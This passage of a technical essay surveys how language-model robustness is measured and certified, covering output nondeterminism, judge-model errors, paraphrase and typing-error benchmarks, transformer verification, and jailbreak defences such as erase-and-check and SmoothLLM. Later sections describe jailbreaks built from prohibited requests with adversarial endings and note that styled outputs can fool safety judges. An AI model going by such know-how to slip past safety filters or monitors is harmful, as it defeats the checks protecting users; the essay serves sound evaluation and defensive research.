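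These models are now old, but newer ones vary too. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports an experiment that sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In three runs of a task that involved writing software test cases, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96%, although the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

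Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces much of the variation to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the token scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. A user can therefore get different replies to the same prompt because of other people's requests.

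Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are correct, so a test of whether outputs are acceptable would not penalise this difference.

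When Thinking Machines replaced the calculations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The replacement was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the replacement and 42 seconds with an improved one. Most users of a commercial service cannot make this change.

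A system can give the same output every time it receives a given prompt and still not be robust. If "300" and "3,000" have nearly equal scores, a single typing error in the prompt might change the answer from one to the other. A tester would not discover the near-tie by repeating the original prompt.

### Separating the perturbation from the variation

A tester who compares one reply to the original prompt with one reply to a reworded prompt can mistake the model's ordinary variation for an effect of the rewording. Suppose a model answers "300 mg" 95% of the time and "3,000 mg" 5% of the time, whatever the wording. Two independent replies then disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, even when both answer the same prompt. The tester will therefore find disagreement in about 9.5% of pairs and may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to wording.

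Cho and colleagues checked for this problem by running 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. That is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, but less so for an assessor comparing a failure rate with a threshold, because 38% of the tests failed in five runs or fewer. The researchers also repeated only the failed tests, so they could not see how many of the passed tests would have failed on another run.

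A sounder comparison starts with repeated replies to both versions of each question. Suppose a tester has 200 questions and collects ten replies to each original and ten to each reworded version. Of the 2,000 replies to the originals, 96% are acceptable, compared with 94.5% of the 2,000 replies to the reworded versions. To find out whether chance could explain the drop of 1.5 points, the tester can use a permutation test:

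1. For each question, put all 20 replies together and divide them at random into two groups of ten.
2. Calculate the difference in acceptable replies between the two sets of groups, across all 200 questions.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If a drop of 1.5 points or more appears in only 1% of the random divisions, output variation is an unlikely explanation. The tester can apply the same procedure to the distance D, which would also reveal changes that cancel out in the average, such as better answers to some questions and worse answers to others.

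The test does not require results to follow a bell curve, which is an advantage because Atil and colleagues found that accuracy over 20 repeated runs did not follow one. It does require that the wording of the question be the only systematic difference between the replies. If the tester sends all the originals at night and all the reworded versions at midday, the server's load could affect the result, so it is better to alternate them.

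A statistically significant drop may still be too small to matter. With enough replies, the test would detect a drop of a tenth of a point. The tester should therefore also compare the confidence interval for the drop, not just the measured drop, with the organisation's threshold.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated replies can also give a warning about a single question when nobody knows the right answer. Shannon entropy is a poor guide here because it also rises with harmless freedom of wording. Farquhar and colleagues removed much of that effect by calculating entropy over meanings. Their program samples ten answers to a question, uses a language model to check which answers entail each other, and puts equivalent answers in the same group. It then calculates

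SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x),

where P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to x falls in group c. If the service does not reveal its token probabilities, the program can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

Here is what this gives for three possible batches of ten replies to the dose question.

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say "300 mg" and one says "3,000 mg" | 0.33 | 90% |
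| All ten say "3,000 mg" | 0 | 0% |
| Five say "300 mg" and five say "300 mg, at most four times a day" | 0.69 | 100% |

The method works on the first batch, where the entropy is above zero because the model sometimes gives a different dose. The other two batches show its main limits. The second contains a consistent error, which has the lowest possible entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors. The third has the highest entropy although every reply is safe, because the extra detail splits equivalent advice into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar mistake in their own results, where the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

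Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wording and 50% for chance. This is useful for deciding which answers a person should check first, but it still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old.

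Even so, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". A gate that passes every low-entropy answer would pass the second batch. Newer models won't remove this weakness, because the calculation doesn't compare answers with the protocol. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, the measure depends only on the model's own output distribution.

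Rewording the question may expose some errors that repetition does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that an equivalent wording corrects from wrong answers that recur under any wording. A model might answer "3,000 mg" every time to one version of the dose question and "300 mg" every time to another. Each version has an entropy of zero, and only a comparison between them reveals the problem. (The paper calls errors that recur under any wording "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors that change from one run to the next.)

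The extra computing is a smaller obstacle. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one, and comparing them takes more. The estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Errors in judge models

All of these criteria require deciding whether a reply is acceptable or whether two replies match. For the dose question, a program could extract the number and compare it with 300, but it would accept "300 mg every hour". Free text usually needs a reader, and people are too slow to read 12,000 replies for one question. Testers therefore often use a judge model, which decides whether another model's output is acceptable.

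A judge model makes two kinds of error. It rejects some acceptable replies and accepts some unacceptable ones. Both can reverse the result of a test with a strict threshold. Suppose the hospital requires 99% acceptable replies:

- A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable replies gives a perfect model a score of 97%, so no model is likely to pass.
- A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of unacceptable replies gives a model with a true rate of 98.7% a score of 98.7 + 0.3 × 1.3 ≈ 99.1%, so the model passes when it should fail.

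*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the score with a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of acceptable replies that it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of unacceptable replies that it rejects. If θ is the true share of acceptable replies, the judge will on average accept a share

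p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For example, if the judge accepts 96% of all replies, with q₁ = 0.97 and q₀ = 0.90, the corrected share is 0.86 / 0.87 ≈ 98.9%. This is just below the threshold, but the calibration set adds uncertainty. If the estimate of q₁ comes from 200 acceptable replies, of which the judge accepted 194, the true value could plausibly be between 93.6% and 98.6%. The corrected share could then range from about 97% to 100%, even if the other two figures were exact. The hospital could not tell whether the model had passed without a much larger calibration set or a more accurate judge.

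The correction also fails if the judge is no better than chance, because q₀ + q₁ is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. This can happen in safety testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful output often performed close to chance when the attacks, models or types of harm differed from those used to validate the judges.

Smaller changes can also make judges less accurate. When Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed features such as the outputs' style in *Know Thy Judge*, the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges missed every harmful output when the outputs were designed to deceive them.

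A robustness test is especially exposed to this problem because a perturbation may affect the style of the replies as well as their quality. Suppose 97% of replies to the original prompts are acceptable, and the judge's only error is to accept 10% of the unacceptable ones. The measured share is then 97.3%. For the reworded prompts, the true share falls to 96%, but the replies are in a different style and the judge accepts 34% of the unacceptable ones. The measured share rises to 97.4%, although the true share has fallen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justification, and adds that even a small remaining bias can make the wrong model appear better when two are nearly tied. The same reasoning applies to two versions of a prompt, so the tester needs human labels for replies to both.

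## How do models respond when a prompt is reworded?

To test a model on reworded prompts, a tester has to decide which rewordings ask for the same thing. With photographs, the tester can set a maximum distance ε from the original and treat every altered image within it as needing the same answer. There are several ways to measure distance between texts too, but none reliably identifies the prompts that need the same answer.

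### Distances between texts

Edit distance, counted here in words, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Adding "not" after "should" in "You should take these tablets with food" is a single edit that reverses the advice. "Swallow the pills during a meal" gives the same advice as the original but shares no words with it, so it is seven edits away. A ball with a radius of one edit around the original would therefore include the dangerous sentence but not the harmless paraphrase.

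Word overlap has the same weakness. It is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Here it is 7/8 (0.88) for the reversed advice and 0 for the paraphrase. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured average overlaps of about 0.72 for reversed statements and 0.06 for faithful rewrites in a small test set.

Synonym substitution is meant to replace words only with others of similar meaning, but many words have several senses. "Right" and "correct" are synonyms in "the right dose" but not in "the right arm". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) examined four common substitution methods and found that a large fraction of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. This happened partly because programs took synonyms from a dictionary database without checking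 which sense the sentence used.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that related texts get similar lists. Testers usually compare two lists, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Frias audited a working software system's filter, which raised an alarm if a rewritten instruction had a cosine below 0.60 with the original. He tried 56 changes that altered the meaning, and the filter missed all of them because each scored above 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Some embeddings do better. When he held word overlap equal, the best two of the nine set-ups he tested ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

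Raising the cut-off, however, can make the test look easier than it should. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, used a cut-off of 0.90 and warns that a stricter one would exclude more of the paraphrases on which the models fail.

A paraphrase can change every word as long as it keeps the meaning, but small differences in meaning can be hard to notice when the paraphrase is fluent. "Take one tablet every six hours" and "Take one tablet four times a day" look equivalent, yet a patient could follow the second by taking all four tablets between breakfast and dinner.

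### Who decides that the meaning is the same?

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC leaves this decision to the tester. The tester must document and justify how they altered the data, including any automated tool they used, but the draft doesn't prescribe a check that the meaning stayed the same.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. The paper tests this for four risky kinds of change: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A judge model found 5 failures in 2,400 altered questions, or 0.2%, and it agreed with human experts on 94% of a smaller sample. The failures involved details such as a split in "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities. The paper also reports an average cosine similarity of 0.962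 between the original and altered questions. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, since Frias's reversed drug instruction scored 0.961, although with a different embedding.

Whole-sentence rewrites fail more often. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts. The researchers discarded 23 rewrites (about 8%) because at least one of two judges rejected them. They then read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes in meaning.

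Automatic checks can also be much less reliable than this. For *Say It Another Way* (2025), Chataigner, Ma and colleagues had people assess 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for meaning, naturalness and whether each made only the requested change. They then built an automatic filter and compared its decisions with the human ones. Of the paraphrases that passed the filter, people had accepted 93% of those in a more formal style, but only 43% of those that switched between the active and passive voice.

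Models do worst against programs that search for changes that break them. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate whether meaning survived the word substitutions that four such programs had used to fool a text classifier. For the best program, people at least somewhat agreed that it did in only 24% of substitutions. Most attacks change several words, and every change has to preserve the meaning. At 24% per word, two changes both do so about 6% of the time, and three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

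These programs keep a substitution when it changes the classifier's label, and changing the meaning of the text is one of the easiest ways to do that. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that the success rate of two attacks fell by more than 70 percentage points when their similarity limits were tightened to match human judgement. A tester who looks for the worst wording therefore needs a stricter check on meaning than one who picks wordings at random.

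### Early studies of prompts

CheckList, the source of several text examples in Part 3, appeared in 2020, before chat models were common. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues published PromptRobust, a benchmark for language models. Romanou and colleagues describe it as combining changes to the structure and style of prompts. Zhu and colleagues' related software library, PromptBench, applies such tests to the instructions in a prompt.

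In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that changes a prompt's separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering but not its words, so "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". They then tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

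The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models and extra worked examples did not remove the effect. No format suited every model. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, another format had a 14% chance of reversing their order by at least as much.

*State of What Art?* (2024) tested paraphrased instructions using 20 models and 39 tasks, and found inconsistent results across paraphrases. The models might have seen some of the paraphrases in training, so the researchers repeated the analysis with instructions that people wrote after the models were trained. They found similar inconsistencies.

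### Typing errors, formatting and added text in newer models

Romanou and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of more recent models. They altered questions from six multiple-choice test sets in four ways. They changed individual words with typing errors, extra spaces and deletions; padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines; added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrased the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

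| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word changes were severe. In the typing-error test, the program had a 50% chance of altering each word, far more than most people mistype. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may perform better at its usual settings.

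Irrelevant text had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 1.0 point when the prompt included a persona and 0.6 points when it included an emotional phrase. GPT-5 lost about 4 points in each case. Llama-3.1 (8B) lost nearly 15 points when the prompt included the persona.

Combined changes can reduce accuracy much more than single changes. On one test set, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3 (8B) by up to about 45 points. The order of the two changes also mattered, so testers need to report it.

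Asking a model to reason step by step raises its accuracy but only slightly protects it against changes in wording. In a test of three kinds of word change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger drop in an older model, GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but typing errors then cut it to 70%.

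In programming tasks, models sometimes copied the altered spelling into their code. For example, a prompt with split words led to the line "return numbe r". The line does not run, so the program fails its tests even though its logic is right.

A change in average accuracy can hide answers that move in both directions. Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked at individual questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance across all questions and wordings has two parts:

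Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item measures how much the share of right answers varies between questions, and V_prompt measures how much the result varies between wordings of the same question. Suppose a test has two questions, each in four wordings, and a model answers the first correctly in all four wordings and the second in two. The shares of right answers are 1 and 0.5, so V_item is 0.0625. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.25, so V_prompt, their average, is 0.125. Wording accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two-thirds, of the total variance.

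Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for about half the variance in most models with publicly available weights and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs of the same prompt. Wording can also account for much of the variance when a model rarely fails. For example, it accounts for about half if a model gets 99 questions right in every wording and the hundredth right in half of them.

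### Dialect and language

Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models on general knowledge and social bias. They reworded prompts by changing prepositions, synonyms, voice and formality and, unlike Brittlebench, included a dialect, African American English. The effects varied by type of paraphrase, and the controlled changes exposed weaknesses that unrestricted paraphrasing had hidden. An average over many random paraphrases can therefore look good while one group of users gets worse answers.

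How a dialect counts under Part 3 depends on the documented domain. The developer of ISO/IEC's German speech recogniser could leave Austrian German out of the domain, but the developer of a chat model for the American public cannot justify excluding African American English, because many of the model's users speak it. Translations also depend on the domain. If the developer lists Spanish as a supported language, a Spanish version of a question is a semantic perturbation inside the domain, and a drop in accuracy counts against the model. If Spanish is not listed, the result only helps Spanish speakers know what to expect.

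### Has sensitivity fallen as models improved?

Models have probably become less sensitive to paraphrasing. Every model in the table except GPT-5 lost less than 1 point. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in the behaviour of four models across its 262 rewritten prompts, although this does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one with other wordings. Some of the apparent progress may come from the tests, because language models wrote the paraphrases in both studies. Romanou and colleagues point out that such paraphrases may standardise the language and make a question easier.

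Formatting also seems to matter less in the best models. Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, but lowered those of models with public weights by between 5 and 22 points. The median spread in Sclar and colleagues' tests was 7.5 points, which is only roughly comparable because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

Models show no comparable improvement in handling typing errors and irregular spacing. The two commercial models lost 6.5 and 9.3 points, about the same as far smaller models did. Both commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may do better.

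Model size also doesn't reliably predict robustness. Across the Qwen-3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights, the loss from word changes fell slowly, from 9.3 to 8.5 to 7.5 points, but the loss from padding went from 7.2 to 16.5 to 5.4. Earlier studies disagree too. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one in which larger models were more robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 to 0.156 between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-2-chat, even though average performance improved.

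### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Some test programs accept only answers in a fixed form, such as "B", and would mark "the second option" as wrong. Others ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. If a reworded prompt leads the model to phrase its answer differently, either method can record a right answer as an error.

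Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 prompt templates for each set, and compared the usual scoring methods with scoring by a judge model. With the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more consistent across templates with the judge. For four models with public weights, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

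On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings as steady as the judge model's. Rigid answer matching had caused the unsteady rankings, and a tester can replace it without using a judge model in any task where software can check whether two answers are equivalent.

This criticism weakens the older evidence most. Sclar and colleagues got their main figures by comparing option probabilities, so the scoring may explain much of the 76-point spread. The criticism is less convincing for the newer results on typing errors. Romanou and colleagues read only the letter that a model placed inside an answer tag, so they could have missed some right answers. But they scored paraphrased prompts the same way, and paraphrasing did little harm to most models' scores.

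Hua and colleagues' data also show that a model's overall accuracy can stay steady across templates while individual answers switch between right and wrong. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each test set under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the replies were right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues take the other 73%, where the replies were all right or all wrong, as evidence that templates matter little. On a set of very difficult science questions, the share with mixed results was 48%. Output variation may explain some of the mixed results, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling. A criterion that requires an acceptable answer to every permitted wording would still count many of these questions as failures.

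### Brittlebench as a Part 3 assessment

Brittlebench, a research project, does not claim to follow ISO/IEC's draft, but it includes many of the parts the draft calls for. The table applies the draft to Brittlebench's typing-error test of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Part of the assessment | In Brittlebench | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | English multiple-choice questions from six public test sets | An intended use, and evidence that the questions represent it |
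| Perturbation | A 50% chance of altering each word | A reason to expect so many errors |
| Measure | Accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.4%, a drop of 4.3 points before rounding | Repeated runs, to separate the drop from output variation |
| Threshold | None | A limit that the organisation has set and justified beforehand |

The perturbation is the easiest part of the test to fix. ISO/IEC recommends formally describing the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation, with a justification. Romanou and colleagues give the exact settings of their program, so developers could lower the program's error rate to match their users' real messages and rerun the test.

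The domain needs more work because people rarely send a chat model multiple-choice questions. A developer would have to replace them with requests from a defined use. The models may also have seen these public questions in training. The draft requires testing combinations of perturbations, but Romanou and colleagues did this on only one small model and one test set.

Claude Opus 4.5's 4.3-point drop is neither a pass nor a fail without a threshold. The model would fail with a limit of 3 points and pass with a limit of 5. Either limit might be reasonable for some use, but an organisation that chose one after seeing the drop would be deciding whether the model passed.

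## What can be proved about a language model's robustness?

Tests such as Brittlebench cover only the prompts that somebody tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a property holds over a defined set of inputs, either absolutely or with a stated confidence. The formal methods described in ISO/IEC's Part 2 can produce absolute guarantees, but only for small transformers.

### Passing bounds through a network

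A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property such as "every image in this ball keeps the label 'car'". It starts with a range for each input number, then calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible lead of "car" over every other label is above zero, the property holds.

The simplest verifiers track only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that has only the two ranges must allow for one neuron being 0.6 while the other is 0.4, so it reports an output between −0.2 and 0.2. Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs. Here the formula for both neurons is x, so the verifier computes x − x = 0. Where the network applies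 a curved function, the verifier encloses the curve between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat looser.

Self-attention, the step in which a transformer weighs how tokens influence one another, loosens the bounds much more. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to average the values. Both numbers in these products can vary, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies a varying number by a fixed weight.

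Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclosed each product between two planes. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

If x and y both range from 1 to 3, one valid upper plane for their product is 3x + y − 3. At x = 1 and y = 3 it gives the exact product, 3, but at x = 3 and y = 1 it gives 7, although the product is still 3. Another valid plane, x + 3y − 3, is exact at the second point but gives 7 at the first. Each attention score adds up many such products, so the next layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

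Researchers disagree about which step makes attention hardest to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, point to softmax, which earlier verifiers had bounded only loosely. They found a fast way to compute its exact extremes for given score ranges. In a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images they could certify from 20% to 78% when each pixel value could change by 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. When both can vary, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves every such problem in practical time as the tokens' lists of numbers get longer. The two findings are compatible, because even exact softmax bounds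 start from score ranges that the query-key products have already widened.

Shi and colleagues' results show how quickly the looseness builds up. In ten reviews, they moved the embedding of one word at a time and calculated how far it could move without any risk of changing the predicted sentiment. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest real word that did change the prediction. The average distances were as follows.

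| Layers | Nearest word that changes the label | Distance proved with simple ranges | Distance proved with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.00031 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 |

The nearest harmful word was about equally far away in all three models, but the distance that linear bounds could prove safe was 85% smaller in the three-layer model than in the one-layer model. As layers are added, more attempts end as inconclusive (in Part 2's sense), and the developer cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose.

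### The size of verified models

Shi and colleagues verified models with at most three layers and left out BERT, a widely used text encoder, as too hard to verify tightly. A year later, *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which represents the possible values of the neurons as a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points that can be reached from a centre by moving any amount between −1 and 1 along each of several fixed directions. Neurons that share a direction change together, so the zonotope keeps some of the relations between neurons that simple ranges lose. On average, DeepT certified distances 28 times as large as the previous best method did. It also certified long texts against an attacker who could replace each word with any of its synonyms.

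In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified models with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. For each product, their program searches for the best blend of the two upper planes and the best blend of the two lower planes. On the six-layer models, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did. Each of their 1,400 tests changed a single word, and every model classified reviews as positive or negative.

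The six-layer model has about 9.4 million weights, estimated from the width of its layers and not counting its word embeddings. The largest Qwen-3 model in the OffTopicEval tests has 235 billion, about 25,000 times as many.

Chat models also differ from these classifiers in being decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding ones. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents a verifier for decoders that can handle inserted and deleted words, which shift the position of everything after them. As its title suggests, it centres on a single layer. Ataei used the trained weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 blocks of 12 attention heads, but certified each head separately.

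Combining such partial guarantees is difficult because later blocks can magnify an error. If each of 12 blocks can double an error, one from the first block can grow 2,048-fold (2¹¹) by the end. *BlockCert* (2025) combines errors from single blocks in this way, but states that it does not give a formal guarantee for all possible inputs of a real language model.

Faster verifiers would still leave two other problems. The first is choosing the inputs to cover. Distance between embeddings is an unreliable guide to meaning, and most points in a ball around a word's embedding correspond to no word. The second is choosing the property to prove. With a decoder at temperature zero, a verifier could in principle show that the top-scoring token stays the same at every step of a reply. But the hospital needs replies to be acceptable, even if they differ, so it would have to write its acceptable-output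 set as a formula that a verifier can process. It could write such a formula for a number in a fixed field, but not for a paragraph of advice.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the developer builds a new classifier around the original network without tracing the network's internal calculations. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, uses the network to label them and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much.

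Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, "car" gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and no other label gets more than p_B. The new classifier then returns "car" for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

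For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1, let σ = 0.25, and suppose that 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "car". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 0.90, so every other label has at most 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28,

R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

This allows a single pixel value to change by about 82 of its 255 steps. If all 150,528 values in the photograph change equally, each can move by only about a fifth of a step.

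The method works for networks of any size because it uses only the labels they output. But it requires running the network 10,000 times per image, and the guarantee covers the voting system, not the original network.

Smoothing needs another kind of noise for text because you can't add a number such as 0.25 to a word. One option is to hide words at random. Suppose a system makes many copies of a 20-word message, each showing only four random words, and a classifier with two labels votes on each copy. If an attacker replaces one word, only the votes on copies that show that word can change, which is 20% of them. A label with more than 70% of the votes therefore keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces two words, 37% of the votes can change, so the label needs more than 87%. If the attacker replaces three, 51% can change, so no majority is guaranteed to survive.

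This guarantee covers every possible replacement word, including those that reverse the meaning. The label would stay the same when "with warfarin" becomes "without warfarin", even if it should change.

### Erase-and-check

For safety filters, a guarantee over every possible added word is more useful, because a prohibited request usually remains prohibited when somebody adds gibberish to it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, and some jailbreaks consist of a prohibited request followed by a string of odd tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. The version for added endings, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines it, runs the filter on the whole prompt and on copies with the last token erased,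 the last two erased, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

The proof is short. Let P be a request that the filter flags, and let S be any ending of at most d tokens. When the system receives P followed by S, it erases exactly S at some point and checks P itself. The filter flags P, so the system rejects the whole prompt.

With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this covers about 10⁹⁴ endings for each flagged request, using 21 runs of the filter. The guarantee holds for every input in a defined set, as Part 2 requires of a stability criterion. But the filter must always give the same verdict on the same text, which a language model on a busy server may not do.

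The amount of computation rises steeply if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens, the system has to check all 166,751 versions made by erasing up to three tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* names running time as the method's main limitation.

The guarantee also depends on how many harmful requests the filter catches. If the filter flags 92% of a set of harmful requests in their original form, the system will reject at least 92% of them, whatever ending of up to 20 tokens an attacker adds. The proof doesn't cover the other 8% or any reworded request, which is a new prompt that the filter has to flag separately.

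Checking more versions also creates more false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about software, but erasing its last few tokens leaves "How do I kill a". If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, the system would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would probably be lower because the filter tends to give similar versions the same verdict. Still, the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the erase length grew, especially when Llama 2 was the filter.

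### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies random changes and voting to jailbreaks. The system makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. If each altered copy independently has a probability α of defeating the attack, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

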